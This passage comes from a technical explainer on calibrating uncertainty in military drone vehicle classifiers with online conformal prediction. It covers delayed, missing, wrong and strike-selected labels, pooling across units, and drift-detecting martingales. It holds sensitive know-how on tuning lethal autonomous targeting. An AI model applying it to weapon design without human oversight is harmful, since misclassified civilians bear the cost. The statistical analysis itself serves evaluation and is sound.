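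The developers, drone makers and military insiders interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, more than a dozen in all, consistently said that the quality of such data varies a lot. One developer who builds AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard said that the hard part is getting enough properly labelled data, and that label quality matters far more than model quality. The data are also scattered across units and databases. The founder of a German company put more weight on quantity and credited his system's performance to training on millions of videos.

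A large number of labels may be enough for training, where many small errors can average out. It helps less with calibration, which needs correct labels on images like the ones the drone will see. Millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights is also only roughly a hundred frames per flight, and frames from one flight often show the same few vehicles.

The deeper problem is that an annotation records what a person thought the image showed. The same is true when a unit asks the drone's operator to confirm each label. Let m be the true miss rate, s the share of misses that the operator notices, and f the share of covered cases in which the operator wrongly names a label outside the set. The measured miss rate is then

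m × s + (1 − m) × f.

Suppose new decoys have pushed the drone's true miss rate to 20%, twice the 10% target. The operator, looking at the same images, notices 40% of these misses and wrongly disputes 2.5% of the covered cases. The measured miss rate is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10%, which matches the target.

The operator's errors are probably related to the network's, since camouflage is designed to fool anyone who looks, and this makes them matter more than unrelated errors would. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage structures to their vehicles, so a model trained on older images may not recognise a tank. An annotator who has not seen the new shape may not recognise it either. An operator who sees the drone's prediction set before judging the image may also tend to agree with it, as may annotators who start from a model's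 detections.

A second annotator who sees the same image does little to reduce shared errors. A second source of evidence helps more, such as a thermal image that shows no engine heat, a view from another side, or the close-up from an attacking drone. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know which prediction set the drone issued.

### The vehicles that nobody checks

Even a perfect review after every strike would produce no labels for vehicles that nobody attacked. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. In targeting, the classifier's output influences that decision, and therefore affects which of its errors are discovered.

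Suppose the drone photographs 1,000 vehicles and the unit attacks only those whose prediction set is {tank}. Assume optimistically that the unit also learns the true type of every vehicle it attacks.

| Decision | Vehicles | Sets that missed | True labels obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 300 | 15 | 300 |
| Left alone | 700 | 85 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |

The unit measures 95% coverage, but true coverage is 90%. Measured coverage could instead fall below true coverage if the drone made most of its errors on the vehicles it called tanks.

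The distortion is worst for civilian cars. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vehicles are civilian cars. For 45 of them, the prediction set includes "civilian car", so the unit doesn't attack or check them. The other five get the set {tank}, and the unit attacks them. True coverage for civilian cars is 90%, but the unit has labels only for the five misses, so it measures coverage of zero. If reviewers mistake the burnt-out cars for military vehicles, the labels include no civilian cars, and the unit can't measure coverage for the group where it matters most.

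With no information about the 700 vehicles, overall coverage could be anywhere from 28.5%, if all their prediction sets missed the true label, to 98.5%, if none did. More strikes of the same kind would not narrow this range, even with ten times as many vehicles in the same proportions.

Selection can also hide a change in the enemy's equipment. If tanks under metal shells start to look like trucks, the drone gives them the set {truck} and the unit leaves them alone. The misses do not appear in its records, so an online rule that updates only on attacked vehicles does not enlarge the sets in response. A vehicle left alone sometimes reveals its type later, for instance by opening fire, but only some types do this, so these labels are selective too.

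The unit can narrow the range by sending a second drone to look closely at a random sample of the vehicles it left alone. If it checks 100 of the 700, it can estimate their miss rate, about 12%, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, and overall coverage with a standard error of about 2.3 points. Vehicles move, so the second look has to come soon, and it takes a drone away from the search for new targets, the same competition that Diehl and Sloan observed. To draw the sample, the unit also has to store the image and prediction set for every vehicle it declines to attack. Algorithms that correct for missing labels generally need these records too, but a unit that organizes its records around strikes has no reason to keep them.

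## Online methods for late, missing and wrong labels

ACI assumes that the drone receives feedback on whether each prediction set contained the true label before it issues the next one. In the field, labels can be late, missing, wrong or available only for attacked vehicles. Researchers have adapted the online rules to each of these problems, mostly since 2024, and some of the adapted methods need far more labels than others.

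### Late labels

Suppose the drone classifies 40 vehicles a day and the unit learns each vehicle's true type exactly one day later. Let tau be the delay in images, so the true type for image t arrives just before image t + tau. Here tau is 40, whereas in ordinary ACI it is 1.

Lama El Halabi and Adam Brandt analyse the simplest repair in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. It applies the usual update tau images later:

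alpha_(t+tau) = alpha_t + gamma(alpha − err_t)

The level for image 41 depends only on the level and outcome for image 1, the level for image 42 only on those for image 2, and so on. The rule therefore amounts to 40 copies of ACI that take turns, and each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. The original proof works for each copy, and adding up the copies multiplies the bound by tau:

|miss rate − alpha| ≤ tau × (max(alpha_1, 1 − alpha_1) + gamma) / (T × gamma).

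With gamma = 0.005, the bound is 7,240/T instead of 181/T, so a guarantee of five percentage points requires 144,800 labelled images instead of 3,620.

A sudden change has the same effect. When only new decoys appear, one copy of ACI misses 23 of them before its working level falls below zero. The copies don't share updates, so with a delay of tau the drone misses 23 × tau decoys in a row, or 920 when tau is 40.

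Most of this loss is avoidable. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, also prove that if a single cut-off moves whenever any outcome arrives, the delay adds to the bound instead of multiplying it. In the notation here, the miss rate is then within B/(eta × T) + tau/T of alpha. The same argument works for ACI with one shared working level, which gives the following comparison at gamma = 0.005.

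| Delay tau | Misses in a row, separate copies | Misses in a row, shared level | Largest gap, separate copies | Largest gap, shared level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 181/T | 181/T |
| 10 | 230 | 32 | 1,810/T | 190/T |
| 40 | 920 | 62 | 7,240/T | 220/T |
| 200 | 4,600 | 222 | 36,200/T | 380/T |

When the shared level drops below zero, 39 more misses have yet to be reported. Those reports push it down to −0.179, and the drone then issues about 400 all-labels sets before the level returns to zero. The separate copies issue about 280. That seems acceptable in exchange for avoiding more than 850 misses.

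### When old feedback is still useful

A late label helps only if the conditions that produced it still hold. El Halabi and Brandt measure this with the delay-to-memory ratio, r = tau/L, where tau is the label delay and L is the memory of the errors. They define L as the number of steps after which the correlation between errors has fallen to about 37%.

The simulations used forecast errors with delays from 1 to 40 steps and scored each interval by its width plus a penalty for misses. When the errors were independent, the delay made no difference, and large step sizes only worsened the score, by up to 7%. When each error resembled the ones before it, the ratio r explained the scores much better than the delay tau did, and plotting the scores against r instead of tau reduced their scatter by 79%. These intervals scored better than those for independent errors while r was below about 1. Above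 that, the advantage disappeared and the best step size fell sharply.

The ratio was less informative for other kinds of change. Scatter fell by 46% when only the size of the errors persisted, and by between 9% and 27% when the errors switched between two states. The errors of a drone in a week of fog have a memory of several days, so day-old labels are still useful. If the unit moves between woods and open ground every few hours, day-old labels mostly come from terrain it has left.

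After abrupt changes, longer label delays made the drop in coverage deeper but did not consistently make it last longer. For the largest jump in the average error, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. Recovery was probably faster with the longer delay because the researchers chose the best step size for each delay in hindsight, and long delays got larger step sizes. A unit would have to choose its step size before the change.

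El Halabi and Brandt also extend the earlier bound for an environment that switches between hidden states. The only change is that the average change in the ideal level is measured over tau steps instead of one. In the earlier example of clear weather and fog, a delay of 40 raises the best step size from 0.01 to about 0.06, and the typical error that the bound allows from 14 to 36 percentage points. The larger step size conflicts with the simulations in which errors resembled the ones before them, where small steps did better once the delay exceeded the memory. The bound concerns only coverage, whereas those simulations also penalised wide intervals.

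The drone has one advantage over a forecaster because its current image shows whether it is foggy now. In forecasting, the label is late because the event has not happened yet, so the forecaster doesn't know what the conditions will be when it does.

### Following up only a few vehicles

Waiting for a label can take resources. A second drone may have to keep a vehicle in view until its type becomes clear, and the unit can watch only a few vehicles at once. Wang and Simeone's main method accounts for this limit. It works as follows, where K is the number of vehicles the unit can follow at a time.

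1. If a set lists every label or none, don't follow the vehicle. The first kind of set certainly covers and the second certainly misses, so the cut-off can move at once.
2. Otherwise, decide at random, with a fixed probability p, whether to follow the vehicle. If all K places are taken, the unit can't follow it.
3. Follow a chosen vehicle until its label arrives, however long that takes, up to a known maximum delay.
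4. When the label arrives, move the cut-off by the usual step divided by p, to make up for the vehicles that nobody followed.

A larger p gives more labels but fills the places more often. With the best p, the expected miss rate is within B/(eta × T) + 6.4 × (d/T)^(K/(K+1)) of alpha, where d is the maximum delay. For 20,000 images and a maximum delay of 100, the second term is 46 percentage points with one place and 9 with four.

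The method did better than this in practice. In a test on ImageNet photographs with the same length and maximum delay, it controlled the error about as well with four places as a method with unlimited places, although its sets were larger. A simpler policy always dropped the oldest pending case to make room for a new one. With one place, that policy missed almost all of the tumour area in a tumour-detection test where labels took 32 rounds on average, against a target of 10%. A unit that always sends its second drone to the newest vehicle risks the same result, because the drone leaves each vehicle before the label arrives.

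### Labels that arrive at random

Many labels never arrive at all. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, study a robot arm that learns from a person who corrects it only some of the time. If p_t is the probability that case t gets a label, their rule changes the cut-off only when a label arrives, and divides the step by that probability:

q_(t+1) = q_t + (eta/p_t)(err_t − alpha)

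A label with a 20% chance of arriving counts five times, so on average the cut-off moves as far as it would if every label arrived. The average miss rate is within B/(eta × T) + 1/(p × T) of alpha, where p is the smallest probability of a label arriving. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) states explicitly that this average is taken over which labels happen to arrive, so a single campaign can do worse. With eta = 0.05, p = 0.2 and 1,000 images, the bound is 2.5 percentage points.

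If every image has the same chance of a label, dividing by p only changes the step size. The direct rule with a step of 0.25, run on the 200 labelled images alone, has the same bound. The division matters when some vehicles are easier to check than others. Suppose half the vehicles are in the open, where 50% get a label, and half are in woods, where 10% do. A rule that doesn't divide by these probabilities could settle at a miss rate of 6% in the open and 30% in woods. The miss rate among labelled vehicles would be exactly 10%, because five in six of them are in the open, but the true rate would be 18%. Dividing by the probabilities corrects for this by giving each labelled vehicle in woods five times the weight of one in the open.

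Small probabilities make the rule unstable. With p = 0.01 and eta = 0.05, one recorded miss raises the cut-off by 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the cut-off was 0.82 before the miss, it takes nine labelled cases without another miss to bring it back below 1. At one label per hundred images, the rule will produce sets containing every label for about 900 images.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon's share price, with only 10% of the true prices visible. At small and medium step sizes, it kept coverage near the 90% target with narrow intervals, but at the largest step size the intervals became much wider. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds a way to use prior knowledge about the cut-off without losing long-run coverage. For the drone, such knowledge might come from last winter's campaign.

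All of these methods require a known, nonzero probability that each image will get a label. A unit can meet this requirement by choosing at random which vehicles to check, but not if labels come only from places where a second drone happens to be filming.

### Labels only when the set was right

Suppose an operator inspects each vehicle more closely and either picks its type from the drone's prediction set or reports that the set doesn't include it. The unit then learns the true label only if the set contains it. Otherwise, the unit learns only that the label is one of those left out. Researchers call this semi-bandit feedback.

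Both ACI with fixed calibration scores and the direct rule work unchanged, but methods that compare many possible cut-offs do not, because after a miss it is unknown which larger sets would have covered the true label.

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, solve this by choosing at random from a fixed list of cut-offs, favouring those that have done well. When the prediction set contains the true label, the algorithm can score every cut-off on the list. When the set misses the label, it can count every smaller set as a miss too, but it has to use a guess for the larger ones. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who reacts to the drone's earlier sets.

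The amount by which the miss rate exceeds its target shrinks in proportion to √(K ln K / T), where K is now the number of cut-offs on the list. The constants are large. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, with 200 cut-offs and 50,000 images, one term of the bound alone is about 36 percentage points. With a step size of 0.05, the direct rule's bound for the same number of images is 0.04 percentage points. However, Yang and colleagues' method has low regret on a loss that also penalises large sets, and they think a sharper analysis could improve the bound.

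In the experiment, the algorithm did much better than its bound. Its miss rate approached the 15% target both when conditions were stable and when the researchers changed the scoring function over time. An older method, whose guarantee holds only for independent draws from one source, became more and more conservative when the scoring function changed. Bastani and colleagues' method, which received every true label, gave the smallest sets in both settings. On airfoil noise, the new algorithm missed less often than its target but gave larger intervals.

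### Predicting or asking

In a stricter setting, the drone gets no feedback on the prediction sets it issues. For each image, it either issues a set or asks for the true label, for example by passing the image to an analyst with better sources. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* that a long-run guarantee can still hold in this setting.

The algorithm uses a list of thresholds between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the set includes every label whose probability is within 0.3 of the highest. For the earlier image, with probabilities of 0.55 for tank, 0.30 for decoy and at most 0.10 for the other labels, this threshold gives {tank, decoy}. For T images, the algorithm takes these steps.

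1. With probability T^(−1/3), ask for the label and issue no set.
2. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher estimated rewards, and issue its set.
3. After asking, work out what every threshold would have earned on that image. A set that misses earns nothing. A set that covers earns 1 − m(1 − beta), where m is the threshold and beta is a coverage setting that the user chooses.
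4. Scale up the result to make up for the images without labels, and update the estimates.

With beta = 0.9, a set that contains the true label receives a reward of 0.97 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.90 at a threshold of 1, where the set includes every label. This steers the algorithm toward small sets, but missing the true label reduces the reward far more than including a few extra labels does.

Expected coverage is at least beta minus (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), where M is the number of thresholds. With 11 thresholds, the numerator is 4.1.

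| Images | Share of images it asks about | Largest expected loss of coverage | Guaranteed coverage at beta = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 41 points | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 4 points | 86% |

At 1,000 images, ten of the 41 points come from the questions, because the coverage measure counts each question as a miss. About 15 come from the time it takes to move away from poor thresholds, and about 15 more from the noise in estimates based on 100 labels. Raising beta to 1 can lift the guarantee only to 59%. At a million images, setting beta to 0.941 guarantees an expected coverage of 90%, but the unit has to supply 10,000 labels. A second theorem limits the loss in a single run to about 12 points for a million images at 95% confidence.

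The theorem assumes that the opponent fixes the whole sequence of images in advance. The opponent may know the network, the algorithm and the coverage target, and may choose the hardest possible images, but the choice can't depend on what the drone does during the campaign. An enemy who watches which vehicles the unit attacks and then sends out more of the decoys that worked violates this assumption. Yang and colleagues' method allows such an enemy but requires feedback after every image on whether the prediction set contained the true label.

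Asking for labels on the images that look most doubtful may help when the data follow a pattern, but Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing when to ask can't improve the worst case.

They tested the algorithm on a classifier that sorts prompts for language models into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on adversarial rewrites of potentially harmful requests. The algorithm requested labels for roughly 5% of the prompts, and coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum on both kinds of prompt. ACI, which received every label, gave slightly smaller sets at the same coverage. On the rewritten prompts, with beta = 0.75, increasing the number of thresholds from 8 to 64 reduced the average set size from 5.75 labels to 2.99, but also lowered coverage from 78% to 72%.

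### Labels that depend on the attack

Selective labels cause a different problem from labels that go missing at random. Suppose a share p of the vehicles get a label, because the unit attacked them, and ACI holds the miss rate among them at alpha. If the sets for all other vehicles miss at a rate u, the overall miss rate is

p × alpha + (1 − p) × u.

Suppose 20% of the vehicles get a label. If ACI meets its target miss rate of alpha = 0.1 on those vehicles, but 40% of the prediction sets for the other vehicles miss, the overall miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 34%.

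The unit can't find u from its records. Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* that the same observed data are compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 1 on the cases without labels. A guarantee for all vehicles therefore needs an assumption about how labels arise. The simplest assumption is that a label is equally likely to arrive whether or not the set missed. If that fails, the overall miss rate exceeds the measured one by −Cov/p, where Cov is the covariance between a case's chance of getting a label and whether its set missed. Here Cov is −0.048 and p is 0.2, which accounts for the gap of 24 percentage points.

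Dividing each step by the probability of a label doesn't help on its own, because a vehicle that the unit leaves alone has no chance of getting one. The unit can fix this by inspecting some of the vehicles it does not attack, chosen at random. If it inspects 5% of them, it divides the step by 0.05 for those. For 1,000 vehicles and a step size of 0.05, the bound on the average miss rate over all vehicles is then four percentage points. This takes about 40 inspections if the unit leaves 800 vehicles alone. But a single miss among the inspected vehicles raises the cut-off by 0.9, which usually leads to a run of sets that contain every label. A step size of 0.005 would avoid this but raise the bound to 22 points.

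Selection can also stop labels from arriving at all. Suppose the unit attacks only vehicles with the set {tank} and gets labels only from attacks. If a run of misses pushes the working level below zero, every set lists all four labels, so no attacks follow and no labels arrive to raise the level again. Wang and Simeone's method avoids this by treating each all-labels set as covered without waiting for a label. The level then rises until the drone gives smaller sets again.

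### Pooling labels across units

A unit that confirms two vehicles a week could use labels from other units. If 420 units with the same rate shared one instance of ACI, they would collect 3,620 labels in just over four weeks, which would take one unit almost 35 years. However, the guarantee would apply only to the miss rate across all the units. One unit could miss on every vehicle and add only 0.24 percentage points to that rate.

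Tu and Giesecke propose a compromise that sets each unit's cut-off from the latest scores of the other units, with more weight on those whose past inputs were similar. A unit without labels therefore still benefits from its peers. The method also keeps a separate working level for each unit and updates it with the ACI rule when that unit gets a label, so a unit with many labels can correct for its own conditions.

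The tests used hourly share prices, sales of retail items and household electricity use. Only 20% of the target outcomes, chosen at random, became visible. Nearly every method reached the intended 90% coverage on average, so the table shows coverage for the worst-covered tenth of the targets.

| Method | Share prices | Retail sales | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fixed level | 64% | 58% | 65% |
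| Similarity weights only | 77% | 70% | 76% |
| Own working level only | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| Both | 85% | 85% | 86% |

Coverage for the worst-covered targets rose by more than 20 percentage points in every test but stayed below 90%. The tests were easier than the drone's situation because between 280 and 454 peers reported a true outcome in every round, whereas other drone units would also be short of labels.

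Without an assumption that links the units, no amount of past data can show whether pooling will work for the target. Tu and Giesecke construct two situations that look identical in all the data available before the new outcome. In one, the peers resemble the target and the method never misses, while in the other they don't and it misses half the time.

The method also never sets the cut-off above the largest peer score, so it avoids sets that contain every label. This keeps the sets informative but removes the guarantee that a run of misses will end. Long-run coverage therefore requires the further assumption that the target's score exceeds every peer's at a rate below alpha. A new decoy that appears on only one part of the front could violate this assumption.

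### Wrong labels

A wrong label can hide a miss or invent one. Let m be the true miss rate, a the share of misses that the unit records as covered, and b the share of covered cases that it records as misses. By the previous section's formula, the recorded miss rate is m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b. ACI holds the recorded rate at alpha, and solving for the true rate gives

m = (alpha − b) / (1 − a − b).

The formula assumes that a and b are constant, b is below alpha and the result lies between 0 and 1. With alpha = 0.1, it gives the following rates.

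| Misses recorded as covered (a) | Covered cases recorded as misses (b) | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 0% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Any | More than 10% | Every set pushed towards all labels |

The third row shows the operator from the previous section, who noticed only 40% of the misses. In the last row, the recorded miss rate stays above 10% even if the drone never misses, so ACI keeps enlarging the sets. A strict target makes this more likely. At alpha = 0.01, this happens if the operator disputes slightly more than one correct set in a hundred.

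The fifth row shows that the sets become too large even when covered cases and misses have equal error rates. Covered cases are much more common, so most of the errors record covered cases as misses. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) found the same effect in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*. They used the direct rule on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 labels, and reversed each outcome with a fixed probability. As this probability increased, coverage rose further above its 90% target and the sets became larger.

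Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for errors that follow no pattern, including errors that an opponent chooses. Let H be the number of hidden misses and V the number of invented ones. The miss rate is then within

(B + eta)/(eta × T) + |H − V|/T + max(alpha × H, (1 − alpha) × V)/T

of alpha. The middle term is the imbalance between the two kinds of error. The last one allows for the cut-off drifting outside its normal range. If the drone misses 200 of 1,000 vehicles and the unit records half of these as covered, H is 100 and V is zero. With eta = 0.05, the bound is 2.1 + 10 + 1 = 13.1 percentage points, and the actual gap is 10.

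Drift in the cut-off can do damage long after the labels improve. Suppose the drone's sets always contain the true label, but the operator disputes 12% of them. With eta = 0.05, the cut-off rises by 0.001 per image on average, so after 10,000 images it has risen by 10 on a scale that ends at 1. If the operator then stops making mistakes, the drone issues about 2,000 more sets containing every label before the cut-off returns to its normal range.

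The paper's simplest remedy keeps the cut-off from drifting without limit and needs no extra data. When the cut-off is at or above the largest possible score, the set lists every label and must contain the true one, so the algorithm ignores any report of a miss. When the cut-off is below zero, the set is empty and cannot contain the true label, so the algorithm ignores any report that it did. Between these limits, the algorithm still relies on the reports, so an operator who overlooks half the misses in that range still causes a true miss rate of about 20%. Another version adds a correction for the reporting errors, and its guarantee depends on how good that correction is. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, both versions brought coverage close to the target with much smaller sets than the ordinary rule.

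A unit that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct for them by changing ACI's target to alpha(1 − a − b) + b. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, it would aim for a recorded miss rate of 5% to get a true rate of 10%. To estimate a, it needs cases where better evidence, such as an inspected wreck, shows that the set missed. If reviewers overlooked 15 of 30 such misses, the 95% confidence interval for a would run from about 0.32 to 0.68, and the true miss rate could be between 7% and 16%. The estimate also goes out of date when the enemy improves its decoys. If a new type fools reviewers four times in five instead of one in two, the same 5% target allows a true miss rate of 25%.

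## Choosing a guarantee for three kinds of weapon system

The guarantee a weapon system can have depends mainly on how many true labels become available before conditions change. The three hypothetical systems below all use the drone's vehicle classifier with a target miss rate of 10%, but they differ in what anyone learns after the classifier issues a prediction set.

### A classifier whose output analysts check

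In the first system, the classifier runs at a ground station and an analyst labels every image before seeing the prediction set. If the analyst labels 200 images a day and conditions change about every ten days, the classifier gets about 2,000 labels between changes, and each label arrives before the next image.

ACI suits this system. With a step size of 0.05 and the working level capped at 0.1, at most 203 of the 2,000 sets can omit the analyst's label, regardless of the images. Because the analyst names the type of vehicle, the developers can also run a separate cut-off for each label. If 100 of the vehicles are civilian cars, the direct rule guarantees at most 14 misses among them.

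These limits apply to misses measured against the analyst's labels, so they don't cover misses that the analyst also overlooks. To estimate how common those are, the unit has to compare a random sample of the labels with better evidence, such as close-ups from another drone. Even with perfect labels, no individual prediction set has a guaranteed chance of being right.

### A fleet of reusable surveillance drones

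The second system has 40 drones that each photograph 40 vehicles a day. The unit can't check all 1,600 vehicles, so it picks 12 a day at random and sends another drone for a closer look. All 40 drones share one working level, which they download before each day's flights. If conditions stay the same for five weeks, the fleet collects 420 labels.

ACI still limits the long-run miss rate, but less tightly. All 12 of a day's checked sets can miss before the level changes, so misses can exceed 10% of the 420 checked sets by 12 instead of three. At most 54 sets, or 13%, can omit the true label. Because the unit chooses which vehicles to check at random, it can apply this figure to all the vehicles, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. It can't do so if some vehicles drive away before the second look, because moving vehicles may be harder to classify than parked ones.

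The fleet's average can hide a faulty drone. Each drone contributes only about ten of the labels, so the fleet would still meet its 10% target if four drones missed every vehicle and the other 36 missed none. A separate working level for each drone would limit each one to three misses in its ten labels, but the fleet could then have 120 misses instead of 54. The correction would also be slow, because a drone gets a label only about every three days and would issue about 400 sets before its third recorded miss.

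### A munition that sends nothing back

The third system is an expendable munition that searches an area for a vehicle and attacks only if the prediction set is {tank}. It has no data link after launch, so it supplies no labels, and any guarantee has to come from trials before launch.

Suppose the developers have 999 labelled images from independent, realistic trials and allow for a total variation distance of up to 0.05 between the trials and the war. If they set the cut-off at the 950th smallest score and the distance stays within that limit, the prediction set for a launch contains the true label with probability at least 90%, averaged over the trials and the launches. If they know the likelihood ratio for the target area, they can use it to weight the trial scores instead of allowing for a fixed distance.

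*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that was also calibrated entirely before flight. It warns a test pilot 0.25 seconds before an aircraft becomes unsafe. The team, from Stanford and the US Air Force, simulated an aircraft with uncertain parameters until they had 50 unsafe runs. The lowest miss rate that 50 runs can guarantee, unless the monitor warns all the time, is 1/51, or about 2%. In tests on 500 simulated runs, the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. However, the test runs used the same range of parameters as the calibration runs, so the premise that test conditions match calibration conditions was true by design. That premise is not assured for a munition, because its trials may have used different decoys from those it meets in combat.

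A 10% average can describe a fleet of munitions but not a single launch. One set either contains the true label or omits it, so its miss rate is 0% or 100%. Over N launches, the expected miss rate is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N,

where pᵢ is the probability that launch i misses. An average of 10% is compatible with a very high value for some launches. Suppose 90% of launches take place in clear weather, where 2% of the sets miss, and 10% in fog, where 82% miss. The fleet's average is exactly 10%, but a commander who launches in fog should expect the set to be wrong.

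Unlike ACI's average, this one does not hold for arbitrary data. No outcomes arrive, so the cut-off never changes, and an opponent with a good enough decoy can make every launch miss. If a reconnaissance drone films what each munition hits, the developers can adjust the cut-off for the next batch. ACI then limits the misses over many batches, but a whole batch of 50 can miss before the first correction.

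The average also doesn't give the error rate among attacks. If 300 of 1,000 launches end in an attack and all 100 errors are among them, a third of the attacked vehicles are not tanks.

### Memory and computation on board

Conformal methods need little memory compared with the classifier. A classifier with two million parameters takes about 8 MB at four bytes per parameter. The table also assumes four bytes per number, with 1,000 stored scores.

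| Method | Extra memory | Work for each image | Work for each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rule | One cut-off, 4 bytes | Four comparisons | One addition |
| ACI with calibration scores | One working level and the scores, 4 kB | One look-up and four comparisons | One addition |
| Likelihood-ratio weights | Scores and running totals of the weights, 8 kB, plus the ratio model | Run the ratio model, then about ten steps to find the cut-off | None |

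ACI adds only one stored number to ordinary split conformal prediction. The memory and computation needed for weighting depend on the ratio model. A logistic regression on 512 features that the network already computes takes 2 kB and about 500 multiplications per image. A second neural network with five million parameters would take 20 MB and might need more computation than the classifier.

The munition can avoid most of this cost. If the weights depend only on whether the vehicle is in woods or in the open, a computer on the ground can work out both cut-offs before launch. The munition then stores two numbers and needs only a way to recognise the terrain. Memory is therefore unlikely to decide the choice of method, even on a detector as small as the one in the British satellite trials.

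Some conformal monitors need more memory because they store examples as well as scores. Feldman and colleagues' monitor compares the aircraft's predicted state with stored states from safe and unsafe runs. With 50 states from each of 1,000 safe runs and six numbers per state, the safe examples alone would take 1.2 MB.

### A running bet against exchangeability

Calibration can lapse without any visible change in the prediction sets, so a fielded system needs a way to detect the lapse. A conformal test martingale does this by betting against exchangeability as labels arrive. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version.

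1. When a true label arrives, compute its nonconformity score and its p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. Break ties at random.
2. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1, and multiply it by 1.5 − p after each case.
3. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c.

If the data are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever the earlier ones were. The multiplier then averages 1, so the bet is fair. If new decoys give unusually high scores, the p-values are small, the multiplier is close to 1.5 and the wealth grows.

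Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches c to at most 1/c when the data are exchangeable. Fair bets can't raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1, even if the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches c. The expected wealth is then at least c times the probability of reaching c, so that probability is at most 1/c. The bound covers the whole campaign, however often anyone looks at the result.

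For a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, the threshold is 100. If the drone has 1,000 old scores and then detects only decoys, each scoring higher than everything before it, the alarm comes at the 12th decoy, because 1.5¹² is about 130.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. A miss at the 10% level means a p-value of about 0.1 or less. If the miss rate rises to 40% and the other p-values stay evenly spread, the wealth grows by about 10% per case and reaches 100 after roughly 49 labels. If the miss rate rises only to 20%, a bettor who stakes everything each time needs more than 4,000 labels, while one who stakes half needs about 350. Both figures are optimistic, because the new scores also enter the list and gradually make later scores look normal.

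A long quiet period also delays the alarm. When nothing changes, the full bet typically loses about 4% of its wealth per case, so its wealth is about 0.01 after 100 quiet cases. Reaching 100 then takes 23 decoys instead of 12.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) solves this problem by starting a new bet at every case, each with its own weight. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 cases. With the simple bet above, the best of these bets detects the decoys about 18 cases after they appear, however long the quiet period was. To limit the probability of any false alarm to 1%, the developers must choose weights that add up to at most 1. If they spread the weights equally over 1,000 starting points, a single bet must grow 100,000-fold to raise an alarm, which takes about 29 decoys.

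Units that learn only whether each prediction set contained the true value can bet on misses instead of p-values. They multiply the wealth by 4 after a miss and by 2/3 otherwise, so the average multiplier is 1 when the miss rate is 10%. Starting from a wealth of 1, four misses in a row take it past 100 and trigger the alarm. If the miss rate rises to 40%, the alarm takes about 15 labels, compared with 49 for the bet on p-values. A bet designed for a rise to 20% multiplies the wealth by 2 after a miss and by 8/9 otherwise, and takes about 100 labels to detect that rise.

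The bet on misses is fair only if the chance of a miss never exceeds 10%. An unlucky calibration set can push that chance above 10% even when the data haven't changed, though the unit would probably want to know about that too. The test also requires a fixed cut-off. If ACI is running, it can bring the miss rate back to 10% by enlarging the sets, so the test may never raise an alarm. The system then has to test the scores, or record whether a set built with a fixed cut-off would have contained the true answer.

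### Separating harmless changes from harmful ones

A standard martingale can raise an alarm over any departure from exchangeability, even a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues' bettor can also bet on large p-values, so it may raise an alarm when vehicles move to open ground and become easier to classify.

The solution is to compute the p-values with the likelihood-ratio weights from weighted conformal prediction. If the weights describe a covariate shift correctly, the p-values stay evenly spread and the first martingale's wealth doesn't grow. A second martingale uses only the inputs and triggers adjustments to the weights, and the two tests together suggest the cause of a change.

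| Test on inputs alone | Weighted test | Likely cause | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A mild shift that the weights can correct | More vehicles in woods |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too unlike the calibration images | A new thermal camera |
| No change | Alarm | A new relation between images and labels | Decoys that look like real tanks |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated patients whose risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, depends on age. A mild shift towards younger patients raised no alarm, but a shift to much older patients did, as did a simulated new infection that was especially severe in children. The researchers also report better results than existing monitors on real datasets. The false-alarm theory for the weighted version needs an additional assumption about the data that earlier versions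 of the paper left out.

Only the test on inputs works without labels, and it can't detect the decoys. The standard and weighted tests on scores both need the true label. At two labels a week, labelling even the 12 cases in the simplest example takes six weeks.

### What to do after an alarm

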